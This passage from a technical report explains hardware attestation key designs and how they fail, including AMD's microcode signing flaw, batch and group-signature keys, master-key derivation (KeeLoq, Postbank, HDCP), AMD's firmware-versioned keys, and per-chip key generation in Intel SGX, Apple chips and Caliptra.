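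AMD's processors shared a secret key for checking microcode patches, although a public-key signature can be checked without any secret. Microcode is internal software that helps a processor carry out some of its instructions. Each patch contains AMD's public key and a signature. The processor computes a short hash of the public key, compares it with a stored value, and then checks the signature against a hash of the patch. AMD used CMAC for both hashes. CMAC is a message authentication code and needs a key, so every processor had to hold the same one. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the explanation by the Google researchers who discovered this.

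CMAC processes a message in blocks. Each step combines a block mᵢ with the previous result and encrypts it under the key *k*:

xᵢ = Eₖ(xᵢ₋₁ ⊕ mᵢ),

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. The last step has a small extra adjustment, and its result is the output. Suppose that an attacker changes the beginning of the message, so that xᵢ₋₁ becomes a different value x′ᵢ₋₁. Someone who knows *k* can calculate both values and replace the next block with

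m′ᵢ = mᵢ ⊕ xᵢ₋₁ ⊕ x′ᵢ₋₁.

The input to the encryption is then the same as before, so everything after it is also the same. The altered message has the same hash as the original, so a signature on the original is also valid for the altered message. An ordinary hash function has no key and is designed so that nobody can find two messages with the same hash.

The researchers found that an old AMD Zen 1 processor used an example key from a NIST publication. AMD kept using this key until at least Zen 4. The researchers used it to make new public keys with the same hash as AMD's, and patches that the processor accepted as signed. The key allowed forgery but not decryption, because AMD used it only for checking patches. Even if AMD had chosen a random key, someone could have extracted it from any one processor and used it against the rest.

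The consequences were worst for confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts a customer's virtual machine so that the cloud company running the computer can't read it. AMD warned that an attacker with administrator rights could load malicious microcode and defeat this protection. Cloud companies have such rights on their own computers, so they could carry out the attack themselves.

AMD replaced CMAC in the check with a hash function that has no secret key, so there is no longer a key to extract. Getting the repair to every computer has taken longer. Google reported the flaw in September 2024, and AMD sent a fix to computer makers that December. *EntrySign* (2026), a status page from the makers of Ubuntu Linux, lists server processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. A complete repair requires the computer's manufacturer to provide an update to its BIOS (the firmware that starts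 it). Computers without the update can't load microcode in the new format, and in April 2026 Ubuntu was still adapting its older versions to handle such computers. AMD's attestation reports show whether a computer has the repair, so a customer can refuse to run a virtual machine on one that does not.

### Batch keys and the privacy of users

People can sign in to websites with a FIDO security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or connects to a phone, or with a chip built into their phone. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, sets the rules for these devices, and web browsers use them through the WebAuthn standard. When someone registers a device with a website, the device creates a new key pair for that site alone, so sites can't match their users by comparing public keys. But some sites, such as a bank's, may also want proof that the device is a certified model. If every device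 signed this proof with its own attestation key, sites could use that key to match their users.

Yubico's *WebAuthn Attestation and Authenticator Metadata* explains that FIDO recommends sharing each attestation certificate among at least 100,000 devices to protect users' privacy. Yubico gives all YubiKey 5 Series devices from the same production batch the same certificate. A batch key is a compromise between a fleet key and a device key, and the batch size *g* determines both how much privacy users have and how much harm a leak does. If a manufacturer sells *N* devices in equal batches, a site that sees the certificate learns log₂(N/g) bits about which device it is. With ten million devices in batches of 100,000, that is 6.6 of the 23.3 bits needed to identify one device. Someone who extracts a batch key can forge attestations for all 100,000 devices in that batch.

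In 2019, people who worked on the WebAuthn standard debated how many devices should share a key. Ackermann (2019) proposed telling manufacturers to make batches large enough to protect privacy but small enough that a leak would affect as few users as possible. Ackermann also described a manufacturer that gives one key to ten million devices and has to mark all of them as revoked when one is compromised. Lindemann (2019) wanted an upper limit of perhaps some millions of devices, arguing that a key in more devices is a more attractive target.

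Revocation affects everyone in a batch because a website can't tell them apart. The thief and the honest owners send the same certificate and sign with the same private key, so any rule that rejects the thief's registration also rejects the honest owners'. According to SandboxAQ's *To attest or not to attest, this is the question*, batch attestation is reliable only as long as nobody compromises any device in the batch.

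Lundberg objected that a leak does less harm than this suggests. A FIDO device uses its attestation key only at registration, which is rare. People who have already registered can still sign in with their separate key for each site, and many websites never ask for attestation. This is a good argument about security keys, but only because they rarely attest. A chip that had to attest every day would fail its check the day after its key was revoked, and its owner would notice at once.

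A manufacturer can also make batches too small. Adam Langley of Google reported that some security keys did not seem to follow the 100,000 rule, although their makers claimed FIDO certification. He expected the Chrome browser to replace their attestation certificates with random ones. This restores the user's privacy, but the website can no longer tell what kind of device the user has.

### Certificates issued over the internet

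Android phones also began with batch keys. The factory loaded the same file, called a keybox, onto many phones. It held an attestation key and its certificates. Some of these files leaked, according to the A-SIT Plus page on them. Anyone with a copy could make a modified phone or a PC program pass as a phone from the batch until Google revoked the whole batch.

Google described a replacement for shared attestation keys on the Android Developers Blog in 2022. Each phone has its own secret key, and the factory sends only the matching public key to Google. The phone later generates fresh attestation keys and asks Google's server to certify them. The server checks that the request comes from a phone whose public key the factory reported, then issues short-lived certificates. The phone uses different certificates for different apps, so apps can't compare certificates to match their users. If someone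 extracts a phone's secret key, Google can refuse to issue more certificates to that phone without affecting other phones.

Google required this for new phones from Android 13, but phones that left the factory with only a batch key can't gain a secret of their own afterwards. Both arrangements were therefore still in use in 2026, and Richardson's draft describing phones with batch keys dates from December 2025. While a verifier accepts the old certificates, anyone with a leaked keybox that Google hasn't revoked can imitate an old phone, whatever protections new phones have. An app that accepts only certificates from the new system avoids this, but it turns away customers with older phones.

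The idea predates Android's version. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Key Attestation v2.0* (2015) describes a "Privacy CA", a trusted certification authority that recognises each device by a permanent key and issues certificates for its attestation keys. The device shows its permanent key only to the authority, and it can request a separate certificate for each website. The authority itself could still track people. Janssen Project's *Platform Authenticator Support*, a guide to open-source sign-in software, describes a scheme that limits this risk, in which the manufacturer's authority receives only the new public key and a hash of the registration data, and stores neither.

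These schemes give each device its own secret and keep websites from recognising the device, but they need an online service. The service has to keep running for as long as the devices do, and a device that never connects to the internet can't renew its certificates. The service is also easier to attack than a factory's certificate authority, which can keep its signing machines offline.

### Group signatures

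A group signature scheme gives each chip its own private key but uses one public key for the whole group. A verifier can confirm that a member of the group made a signature but cannot tell which one. Intel put such a scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), into many of its processors. Lindemann recommended a similar scheme, ECDAA, for FIDO devices because it gives each device a different private key without letting anyone link two of its signatures.

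EPID works in three stages. First, the chip picks a secret number *f* and the group's issuer signs it without seeing it, which gives the chip a membership credential. Second, when a verifier asks for an attestation, the chip produces a zero-knowledge proof, meaning one that convinces the verifier of a statement without revealing anything else. The statement is that the chip knows a secret *f* and a valid credential for it. The chip ties this proof to the nonce and the measurements, so it serves as a signature on them. Third, the chip sends two more numbers, a base *B* and

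K = B^f,

calculated in a mathematical group where finding *f* from *B* and *K* is infeasible. The proof also shows that the chip used the same *f* here as in its credential.

The value *K* makes it possible to revoke a single key. If someone posts a stolen secret f* on the internet, the issuer adds it to a list. A verifier who receives a signature takes its base B and computes B^f*. If the result equals *K*, the signature came from the stolen key and the verifier rejects it. Every other chip in the group still passes. Because each signature can have a new base, the verifier has to repeat the calculation for every key on the list, so a list of 1,000 stolen keys adds 1,000 calculations per signature.

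The stolen secret may never become public, though, so EPID has a list of suspicious signatures. If a verifier suspects a signature with the values B₁ and K₁, the issuer can add them to the list, and from then on every chip must also prove that its own *f* does not turn B₁ into K₁. A forger with the stolen key can't prove this. But each entry adds work for all the honest chips each time they sign.

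Both lists work only after someone becomes suspicious, and anonymity makes that less likely. If the base is random each time, a forger can use one stolen key to produce signatures that appear to come from 10,000 different chips, and the verifier cannot count the real number. EPID also lets a verifier require a fixed base, so that the same *f* always gives the same *K*. The verifier would then see that all 10,000 signatures came from one chip, though not which one. A verifier with a different base would see a different *K*, so the two could not match their records. With fixed bases, a group signature works like a separate pseudonym for each verifier. It keeps much of the privacy of a batch key, and revoking a stolen key doesn't harm anyone else.

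### Whether chips in data centres need anonymity

Batch keys and group signatures protect people from having their devices tracked across websites. A data-centre processor belongs to a company, stays in its rack for years and works for many customers, so recognising it twice reveals that the same machine did two jobs but little about any person. A graphics card in a home computer is more like a phone, because it may have only one user.

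However, if a cloud provider's chips show permanent identities to its customers, the customers can estimate how many chips it has. Suppose two customers each rent 100 chips, compare certificates and find five chips in common. If the provider assigns chips at random, the pool holds about 2,000 chips (100 × 100 / 5). A provider may reasonably want to hide this number from competitors, and to keep one customer from learning that it shares a machine with another.

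None of this requires a shared key, because servers in data centres usually have network connections. They can get short-lived certificates from an authority that can identify each chip, as Android phones do, and show customers only those certificates. The authority could be the manufacturer or a regulator. Intel now has a scheme for data centres in which each processor signs with an ordinary elliptic-curve key and has its own certificate, without the anonymity of EPID.

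The anonymity of a shared key is a problem for a verifier that wants to know where chips are. If 100,000 accelerators share a batch key and their owner secretly moves 5,000 of them to another country, the remaining chips can answer every challenge meant for the missing ones, without anyone extracting a key. The verifier would see valid signatures from the right batch and could not tell that some chips had answered twice. With per-device keys, the owner would have to extract 5,000 keys to do the same.

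## Per-device keys derived from a master key

A manufacturer can give every chip its own key and still have only one secret to look after. It picks a master key MK at random and calculates the key for chip *i* from the chip's identifier:

Kᵢ = KDF(MK, IDᵢ).

KDF is a key derivation function, the same kind of function that lets a chip make several keys from one fuse secret. The factory writes Kᵢ into the chip and doesn't need to keep a copy, because anyone with MK can recalculate it from the public identifier. The NIST standard, *Recommendation for Key Derivation Using Pseudorandom Functions* (Chen, 2022), specifies how to build these functions from HMAC, CMAC or KMAC, three widely used message authentication codes. MK is the code's secret key, and the identifier is the message.

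Suppose a factory makes three chips with identifiers 1, 2 and 3, and the function gives K₁ = 9c41…, K₂ = 07e8… and K₃ = d35a… (invented values, shortened from 64 hexadecimal digits). Chip 2 answers a challenge by sending its identifier, its measurements and a tag made with K₂. The verifier, which has MK, calculates KDF(MK, 2), gets 07e8… and recomputes the tag. It has never stored K₂, and it could check a fourth chip without any update.

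A thief who extracts 07e8… from chip 2 can forge that chip's tags, but needs d35a… to forge chip 3's. One way to find it is to guess master keys, calculating KDF(guess, 2) for each until the result is 07e8…. Trying every 128-bit master key at 10¹⁸ guesses per second would take about ten trillion years, while trying every 40-bit master key at a billion guesses per second would take 18 minutes. The device keys would be the same length either way, so their length is no evidence that the master key is safe.

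The function must be one-way, so that nobody can work back from K₂ to MK, and its outputs must be unrelated, so that K₂ doesn't help anyone find K₃. A one-way function can lack the second property. If the manufacturer used Kᵢ = g^(MK + IDᵢ), in the kind of mathematical group that Intel's EPID uses, nobody could find MK from K₂, but anyone could multiply K₂ by *g* to get K₃. Adding the identifier to the master key provides neither property. If MK is 5281, then K₂ is 5283, and the thief only has to subtract 2 to find MK.

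Route Fifty's *NIST guidance on more secure crypto key generation* (2008) quotes NIST's warning that a badly defined key derivation function can leave the derived keys open to attack. iClass, a family of contactless access cards, used such a function, so someone who had one card's key could recover the master key with modest computing power.

### Where the master key is

If the derivation is sound, the damage from one extraction depends on whether the device that the attacker opens contains the master key.

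The safest place for the master key is a server that the manufacturer or operator controls. In *NTAG 424 DNA Personalization*, a support thread about contactless tags, NXP, which makes the tags, suggests storing one master key in a secure module and calculating each tag's key from its identifier. The server can then work out which key to use for each tag, and an attacker who opens a tag finds only that tag's key. The reader has to be online, though, because only the server can check the tag's reply.

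AMD also keeps key material for its server processors centrally. These processors attest with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which differs for each chip and each combination of firmware versions. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), AMD's servers generate each certificate on request and don't store it. Customers can request certificates for firmware that AMD has not released yet. For most of the processors the specification covers, a request can name any of 128 × 128 × 128 × 256 combinations, or about 537 million. AMD is unlikely to have calculated that many public keys per chip in advance, so its servers presumably hold either every chip's secret or a master key that yields them. The specification doesn't state which, but it does state that the system relies on hardware security modules.

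Someone can steal a master key from a server without touching a chip. South Africa's Postbank had to replace 12 million bank cards after employees stole a 36-digit master key, according to Schneier on Security's *Bank Card "Master Key" Stolen* (2020). Someone had printed the key, unencrypted, at the bank's old data centre in Pretoria. *South Africa's PostBank is Replacing 12 Million Bank Cards* (BÎZGĂ, 2020) dates the printing to December 2018, about a year and a half before the replacement became public. FinTech Futures' *Postbank replaces 12m cards after employees steal master key* puts the fraud at about $3.2 million and the expected cost of new cards at about $58 million, or nearly $5 per card.

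Verifiers that have to work offline each need a copy of the master key. KeeLoq, a cipher for the remote controls of garage doors and cars, is the classic example. The manufacturer derives each remote's key from a master called the manufacturer key. Every receiver also stores the manufacturer key, because it must be able to accept remotes bought later.

*On the Power of Power Analysis in the Real World* (Eisenbarth, Kasper and colleagues, 2008) describes extracting both kinds of key by measuring how much power the chips drew. Ten measurements were enough to get the key of one remote. The manufacturer key typically took about 10,000, but an attacker had to extract it only once. They could then copy a remote from a distance by recording at most two of its signals and calculating its key. Although each remote had a unique key, the product line was about as exposed as the Volkswagens that shared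 a key worldwide, except that an attacker had to open a receiver instead of a remote.

A field verifier can keep its master key in a tamper-resistant module, as fare gates on public transport often do. This makes the key harder to extract but does not reduce the number of copies. A city with 5,000 gates has 5,000 modules, and a thief needs to extract the key from only one of them. NXP has described a scenario in which criminals get a fare system's master key by bribery or by attacking a stolen module, and the operator has not built a way to change the keys in its cards.

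A master key is least safe when it is stored on every chip. A manufacturer might do this so that the factory can write identical data to all the chips and each chip can calculate its own key from its serial number. But the serial numbers are public, so extracting the master key from one chip exposes every chip's key, and the master key is in effect a fleet key. Some older Nvidia graphics chips came close to this. Each card had its own key for HDCP, the copy protection on video cables, and stored it in encrypted form in a separate memory chip. According to *The Master Key*, a conference talk by segher and Wanda (2024), the secrets that decrypted it were in read-only memory and were identical in all the graphics chips. These secrets were wrapping keys, not a true master key, because an attacker also needed the encrypted data from each card.

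### Device keys that add up to the master key

HDCP's device keys were all different, but about 40 of them together were enough to compute the master key, a weakness that segher and Wanda exploited with the keys from those cards.

HDCP, which Intel developed, encrypts video between a player and a screen and lets each device check that the other has a licence. The devices come from many manufacturers and have to recognise each other without a server. If each one contained the master key, they would be as exposed as KeeLoq's receivers. The designers also wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates, so they avoided standard public-key methods. They chose a derivation that lets any two devices calculate a common secret even though neither has the master key.

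The master key is a table *S* with 40 rows and 40 columns of 56-bit numbers. Each device has a public vector *v*, a list of 20 ones and 20 zeros in some order, and a private vector *u* of 40 numbers, which a central authority calculates as

u = S × v.

In practice, the authority makes a device's private vector by adding up the 20 rows of the table that the ones in *v* select. When devices A and B meet, they exchange public vectors. A multiplies each entry of its private vector by the matching entry of B's public vector and adds up the results, and B does the same with its private vector and A's public one. The two totals are equal because of how the authority made the private vectors.

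A table with two rows and two columns is small enough to work through by hand. Let all sums keep only their last two digits, as HDCP keeps only the last 56 bits, and let the master table have 37 and 52 in its first row and 52 and 18 in its second. A device with the public vector (x, y) then has the private vector

(37x + 52y, 52x + 18y).

Device A has the public vector (1, 1), so its private vector is (89, 70). Device B has the public vector (1, 2), so its private vector is (141, 88), which becomes (41, 88) after keeping only the last two digits of each number. When they connect, A calculates 89 × 1 + 70 × 2 = 229, and B calculates 41 × 1 + 88 × 1 = 129. Both keep the last two digits and get 29.

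Now suppose that an attacker has extracted A's private vector and wants the master table. Call its entries *a* and *b* in the first row and *b* and *c* in the second. (HDCP's real table isn't symmetric like this one, because players use its rows and screens use its columns, but the argument is the same.) The attacker knows that

a + b = 89 and b + c = 70.

These equations have 100 solutions, one for each value of *b* from 0 to 99. For example, if *b* is 0, then *a* is 89 and *c* is 70, and if *b* is 1, then *a* is 88 and *c* is 69. A third device, C, with the public vector (2, 1), has the private vector (2*a* + *b*, 2*b* + *c*), which equals (89 + *a*, 70 + *b*). Each of the 100 possible tables gives a different private vector for C, so the attacker can impersonate A but not C.

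Then the attacker extracts B's private vector, which adds

a + 2b = 41 and b + 2c = 88.

Subtracting a + b = 89 from a + 2b = 41 gives b = −48, which is the same as 52 when only the last two digits count. Then a = 89 − 52 = 37 and c = 70 − 52 = 18, so the attacker has the whole master table. The attacker can now calculate C's private vector, (126, 122) or (26, 22), without touching C. The attacker can also invent an unlicensed device with, say, the public vector (3, 1), and calculate a private vector for it that every genuine device will accept.

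In this example, extracting one device's key exposes only that device, but extracting a second key exposes every device unless that key is a multiple of the first. If B's public vector had been (2, 2), its private vector would have been twice A's, and the attacker would have learned nothing new from it.

The master table has 40 rows and columns, so the threshold is 40 devices. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues described the attack in 2001, when HDCP was still new, in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*. They generated random sets of public vectors to see how often a set contained enough information to recover the table. This was true of 29.5% of sets of 40, 77.3% of sets of 42, and almost all sets of 50. Devices reveal their public vectors to anyone, so an attacker can check a set before extracting any private keys. Once the keys are extracted, a desktop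 computer can find the master table in seconds.

An attacker with *j* HDCP keys therefore has a blast radius of about j/N until *j* reaches about 40, when the blast radius jumps to 1. At the illustrative prices from the cost formula, extracting 40 keys would cost $5.8 million and expose every HDCP device, whereas exposing 10,000 devices under a sound derivation would cost $205 million. An attacker might not need to extract any keys. Licensed manufacturers could buy 10,000 HDCP keys for $16,000, so a dishonest one could get 40 for $64.

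HDCP's authority could revoke a device by adding its public vector to a blacklist, but the attack made this useless. There are about 138 billion possible public vectors with 20 ones and 20 zeros, and anyone with the master table can calculate a private vector for each. Crosby and colleagues also described a fake screen that repeats the public vector of any player it is connected to, so the player could reject it only by blacklisting its own vector. The authority could sign the genuine public vectors to stop people from inventing devices, but an attacker could still copy real devices and decrypt their video.

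In 2010, segher, Wanda and a friend carried out the attack, starting with between seven and nine keys they found in manufacturers' published firmware updates. The friend then bought about 45 graphics cards from an online shop, and a flaw Wanda had found gave them access to the keys on the cards. They later returned the cards at a small profit because the price had risen. They posted the master table on a public website. According to eWeek, Intel confirmed that it was genuine on 16 September, two days after the first reports.

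The leak did little harm to the film and electronics industries. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* argued that HDCP's main role was to control who could make video equipment, and predicted that large manufacturers would keep buying licences. Intel told Dark Reading, in *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*, that it would use its legal options against unauthorised devices. Legal action could protect HDCP because Intel's likely opponents were companies that sold products openly, but it would be much less useful against someone who forges keys in secret.

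A larger table would raise HDCP's threshold, but each device's key would grow with it. A private vector of 40 numbers takes up 280 bytes, and one that could withstand 10,000 extracted keys would take up 70,000. The cryptographer Rolf Blom proposed a similar scheme with the same trade-off in the 1980s, and tried to get the highest threshold for a given amount of storage. In an early note on the weakness, Crosby suggested issuing at most 39 different keys. That would keep attackers below the threshold, but it would turn device keys into batch keys. If 100 million devices were made, each would share its key with about 2.6 million others.

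The other remedy is to give up linear derivation. Crosby and colleagues estimated that a design with RSA, a standard public-key method, would fit in under 30,000 gates, about three times Intel's limit. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012), the second version of HDCP adopted RSA, along with standard encryption and certificates that the authority can revoke.

### Regional, product and batch keys

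Even with a sound derivation, an operator may not want a single key that opens everything in every verifier. It can derive the keys in steps instead:

region key = KDF(MK, region)
product key = KDF(region key, product)
batch key = KDF(product key, batch)
device key = KDF(batch key, device identifier)

The function is one-way, so someone with a region key can calculate every key below it but not the master key or another region's key. Suppose there are a million chips in ten regions, with ten products in each region, ten batches of each product and 1,000 chips in each batch.

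| Leaked key | Number of such keys | Chips exposed | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master key | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Region key | 10 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Product key | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Batch key | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Device key | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.000001 |

(The batch key here is one that nobody puts in the chips. They contain only device keys.)

These limits apply only if each verifier gets the lowest key that lets it do its job. A garage door opener with a region key can accept new remotes only from its own region. If customers want openers that work with remotes from anywhere, the manufacturer must put all ten region keys in every opener, and one extraction exposes the million remotes again. Likewise, a factory that makes one product for one region needs only that product's key, and a thief there could expose 10,000 chips.

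Smaller groups also make a leak cheaper to repair. If Postbank had divided its 12 million cards evenly among 12 keys, losing one key would have meant replacing a million cards for nearly $5 million instead of all of them for $58 million. But the thieves worked inside the bank, so intermediate keys would have helped only if the bank had kept the master key somewhere else.

Intermediate keys give less protection against an attacker who wants the whole fleet. If field verifiers hold region keys, the attacker has to open one verifier in each of ten regions, which raises the total cost only from $5.02 million to $5.2 million at the earlier illustrative prices. If each verifier held a single batch key, the attacker would need 1,000 extractions and $25 million, but few verifiers could do their work with one batch key.

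AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes an attestation key that gives cloud companies some privacy. AMD derives the key from a 256-bit seed, using a different seed for each combination of cloud company and processor product. The certificate names the company but leaves out the chip's identifier, so the company's customers can't use it to tell its chips apart or count its machines. Anyone who stole a seed could pose as any of that company's machines of that product, but not as another company's.

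### Keys that change with the firmware

A key derivation can use a second input other than a device's identifier. AMD's VCEK also depends on firmware versions, to limit the damage from firmware flaws. The earlier AMD processors that encrypted virtual machines each had one fixed attestation key that nobody could revoke. If a firmware flaw let someone copy that key, the copy would still work after AMD repaired the flaw.

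Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, worked out how the newer keys come about by taking AMD's firmware apart. The chip starts with a secret s₂₅₅, which it calculates from its fuses. To get the secret for firmware version *v*, it applies a hash function *H* 255 − v times:

s₂₅₅ → s₂₅₄ = H(s₂₅₅) → s₂₅₃ = H(s₂₅₄) → … → sᵥ.

For version 3, the chip hashes 252 times and uses s₃ to derive its attestation key. Suppose version 3 has a flaw, and an attacker uses it to copy s₃. The attacker can hash s₃ to get s₂ and then s₁, but can't reverse the hash to get s₄. AMD repairs the flaw in version 4, and the chip then uses s₄. A verifier that accepts only version 4 or later will reject everything the attacker signs. The chain runs downwards so that newer firmware can produce the keys of older versions for cloud companies that need to present an older version for compatibility.

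AMD applies this procedure to eight version numbers in turn. Four are reserved for future use, and the other four cover the bootloader, the operating system of the chip's security processor, the firmware that protects virtual machines, and the microcode. Updating any of these components changes the final key.

This scheme gives no protection once someone has s₂₅₅ or enough of the secrets near it. Buhren and Krachenfels briefly lowered the supply voltage while the security processor was checking a signing key, which made its start-up code accept their firmware as AMD's. They had labelled the firmware version 255, so the start-up code also gave it the secrets for the highest version. From these they could calculate a Zen 3 server processor's attestation keys for every possible combination of firmware versions, including versions AMD had not written yet. Their equipment cost about $42. After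 some hours of tuning for each processor, the attack took between 14 and 47 minutes on average. AMD can't update the start-up code in processors it has already sold, because the code is in read-only memory.

Each processor has its own fuse secret, so extracting one still exposes only one of N processors. But the stolen keys remain valid for as long as verifiers trust that processor, and new firmware no longer helps. AMD publishes a list of revoked certificates in a standard format that identifies each certificate by its serial number. AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero, so the list can't identify an individual stolen key. To reject a particular processor, a verifier has to keep its own list of chip identifiers, which the certificates contain.

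### Whether to derive keys or store them

The simplest alternative to derivation is to give each chip a random key and record it in a database. The database is small, at 32 megabytes for a million 32-byte keys, but it is hard to get it to every verifier and keep it up to date. A verifier with a master key can check a chip that left the factory yesterday, even if the verifier has been offline for a year.

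A master key is also small enough to stay inside a hardware security module, which can calculate device keys without releasing it. A large database of device keys usually has to be stored outside the module in encrypted form, with the encryption key kept inside. Defenders of derivation can therefore reply that the database also depends on a single critical secret.

That reply is only partly right. A thief who steals the database's encryption key also needs a copy of the database, whereas a thief with the master key needs only the chips' identifiers, which are public. The database's owner can also delete the entries for chips that are no longer in use, but a derived key can be recalculated as long as the master key exists. Someone who steals the master key after ten years can therefore calculate the keys of chips from the first year. Nobody is likely to notice, because no chip is missing and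 every forged tag is correct.

Manufacturers can reduce this risk by dividing the master key among several people. A security researcher quoted by FinTech Futures described this as the usual practice, but it did not protect Postbank. Manufacturers can also choose a new master key every year, so that a theft exposes only one year's chips. If verifiers check tags with these keys, the manufacturer must keep each key for as long as that year's chips remain in use. A manufacturer that doesn't need a common master key can pick a separate random key for each year or batch, and a thousand such keys take up only 32 kilobytes.

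If the chips use public-key signatures, the factory can derive each chip's private key, certify the matching public key and destroy the master key at the end of the production run, because verifiers need only the certificates. Derivation then has little advantage over random keys. AMD could not destroy the master key in its present system, because its servers must be able to calculate a chip's key for any firmware version on request.

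If an attacker can reach only the chips, keys soundly derived from a master key kept on a server are as secure as independent random keys. The choice matters against attackers who can reach the manufacturer, such as a dishonest employee, a thief in its data centre, or a government that can order it to cooperate. Any of them could use the master key to sign as any chip, and a verifier in another country would have to trust that none of them had. Splitting the master key or replacing it every year makes such misuse less likely, but the manufacturer can rule it out permanently only by never having the device keys, which is possible if each chip generates its own.

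## Keys generated separately on each chip

If a chip generates its own key, the manufacturer has no copy to lose or hand over. A manufacturer can also write a random number into each chip from a factory server, or let each chip derive its key from tiny physical differences in its circuits. No master key can recreate a key made in any of these ways, but the methods differ in who has held a copy.

### Three sources of a unique key

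The simplest method is injection, in which a factory server generates a random number for each chip and the test equipment writes it to the chip's fuses. This suits cheap chips that have no good random number generator. But the key passes through the server, the test equipment and everything between them, and nobody can confirm by examining the chip that the factory has deleted its copies.

A chip with its own random number generator can make its own key. Apple's Secure Enclave makes its key, called the unique ID, this way, so no copy has existed outside the chip. The generator gets its randomness from several ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates that switch back and forth at slightly unsteady speeds, and processes the result with a standard algorithm (Apple, 2026).

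The third method, a physically unclonable function or PUF, needs no fuses for the key. When a chip starts up, each cell of its working memory settles at 0 or 1. Tiny differences between the cell's transistors decide which, and most cells settle the same way every time. A few thousand cells therefore form a pattern that is different on every chip. (Tee and Happel's proposal for recognising graphics processors also relies on manufacturing differences, but without a secret key.)

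Some cells change from one start to the next, though, and a key with one wrong bit is useless. The chip therefore stores correction data. Suppose it uses five cells, which start as 10110, to hold the key bit 1. It repeats the key bit to get 11111, writes a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 elsewhere, and stores the result, 01001. At a later start one cell flips, and the cells read 10010. Comparing them with 01001 in the same way gives 11011. Most of these digits are 1, so the chip correctly recovers the key bit as 1.

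If each cell has a 5% chance of flipping, a majority vote of five cells gives a wrong key bit only 0.12% of the time, but a 256-bit key would still fail in about a quarter of starts. With 15 cells for each key bit, it would fail about once in 21,000 starts.

The correction data need not be secret if the cells are equally likely to start as 0 or 1. The correction data 01001 could come from the cells 10110 and the key bit 1, or from the cells 01001 and the key bit 0. But if 60% of cells start as 1, the first is more likely. With 15 cells for each key bit, an attacker who reads the correction data can then guess a bit correctly 79% of the time. The chance of guessing the whole key in one try rises from one in 2²⁵⁶ to about one in 2⁸⁸, so designers have to measure this bias and correct for it.

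| Source of the key | Who has held a copy | What a buyer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Factory server, written to fuses | The chip, the server and the test equipment | That the factory deleted its copies |
| The chip's own generator, written to fuses | The chip | That the generator works as described and nobody could read the fuses in the factory |
| Manufacturing variation (PUF) | The chip, while it is switched on | That the factory did not read the cells during testing |

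A PUF makes it harder to extract the key from a chip that is switched off, because there are no fuses to read. It offers much less protection against someone who measures the chip while it is using the key.

### The argument for unique keys

People often justify unique keys by saying that they limit a loss to one chip. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Each chip's key comes from independent randomness, with too many possible values to guess.
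2. Nobody outside the chip has a copy of the key.
3. Nobody can calculate the private key from the chip's public key and signatures.
4. The factory certifies only keys that are inside genuine chips.
5. Therefore, someone who extracts one chip's key can forge attestations for that chip alone.

The conclusion that extracting one key exposes one chip covers only extraction. A manufacturer could truthfully state it even if someone had stolen a database of device keys and exposed every chip in it. The premises matter more than the conclusion because they rule out the other ways of getting keys.

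### Copies at Intel and Apple

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a processor run code in protected areas that the rest of the computer can't read. Each processor with SGX has two root keys in its fuses. Intel generates the root provisioning key, writes it into the processor and keeps a copy. It also writes a random root seal key into the processor, but says it then "removes all traces of the key from its systems".

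Intel keeps a copy of each processor's provisioning key so that it can recognise its own processors. In its current scheme for data centres, a processor derives its certified signing key from the provisioning key and its firmware versions. Intel can do the same calculation and issue a certificate for each version without contacting the machine. Someone with Intel's stored keys could therefore sign as any of those processors, which makes the database as sensitive as a master key even though each key in it is random.

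The seal key protects data that the processor stores for its own later use. Intel can't decrypt this data if it has really erased its copy of the key. When a customer asked on Intel's support forum how the key could be private from Intel, support staff replied that it is "burned in the processor and nowhere else". But if Intel had to remove traces of the key from its systems, the key must have passed through them, and anyone who copied it there would still have it.

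Apple makes a stronger claim about its unique ID. It says the number never leaves the chip, so there is no outside copy to delete. Apple also says the unique ID is unrelated to any other identifier on the device. This rules out deriving it from the processor's 64-bit chip identifier, which Apple says is not secret.

A buyer can't confirm from outside that each chip generates its key randomly. Suppose a dishonest designer replaced the random number generator with the calculation KDF(MK, ID), where MK is a master key that only the designer knows. The keys would all be different and pass statistical tests for randomness, but the designer could recompute any of them. Publishing the design lets outsiders look for such a trick, but they would still have to trust that the factory built the published design.

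### How a factory certifies a key it has not seen

CHIPS Alliance describes how a factory can certify the public key of a chip that contains Caliptra, an open security block, without seeing the private key.

1. The test equipment moves the chip into its manufacturing state with a password-like token. Fuses record each change of state, so the chip can't go back to an earlier one.
2. The test equipment asks the Caliptra block to write the seed of its unique device secret to fuses. In newer versions, the block can take this seed from its own random number generator.
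3. The block derives its key pairs from the secret and produces a certificate request that contains the public key. It adds a tag computed with HMAC.
4. The test equipment passes the request and the tag to a hardware security module, which checks the tag and signs the certificate.
5. The test equipment moves the chip into its production state, which closes most of the debugging access that the factory used.

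The certificate and its signature aren't secret, so the chip's maker can store them in ordinary memory. In the second version of its Caliptra specification, CHIPS Alliance (2025) gives the block's area as about a quarter of a square millimetre and says it starts up and derives its whole chain of keys in less than 200 milliseconds. On a large server processor, space and startup time are therefore no longer good reasons to use a fleet key.

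A dishonest factory worker could generate a key pair on a laptop and request a certificate for it. Certificate requests normally carry a signature made with the new private key, but this proves only that somebody has the key. In Caliptra's procedure, the tag shows that the request came from a real Caliptra block.

The security module needs the HMAC key to check the tag. If the test equipment gave the chip this key, a dishonest operator could use it to make tags for chips that don't exist. The key therefore has to be in the chip beforehand, which in practice means it is built into the circuit logic and identical in every copy of the chip. Someone who extracted it from one chip could forge requests for nonexistent chips, but would also have to get them to the security module, which is on an isolated factory network.

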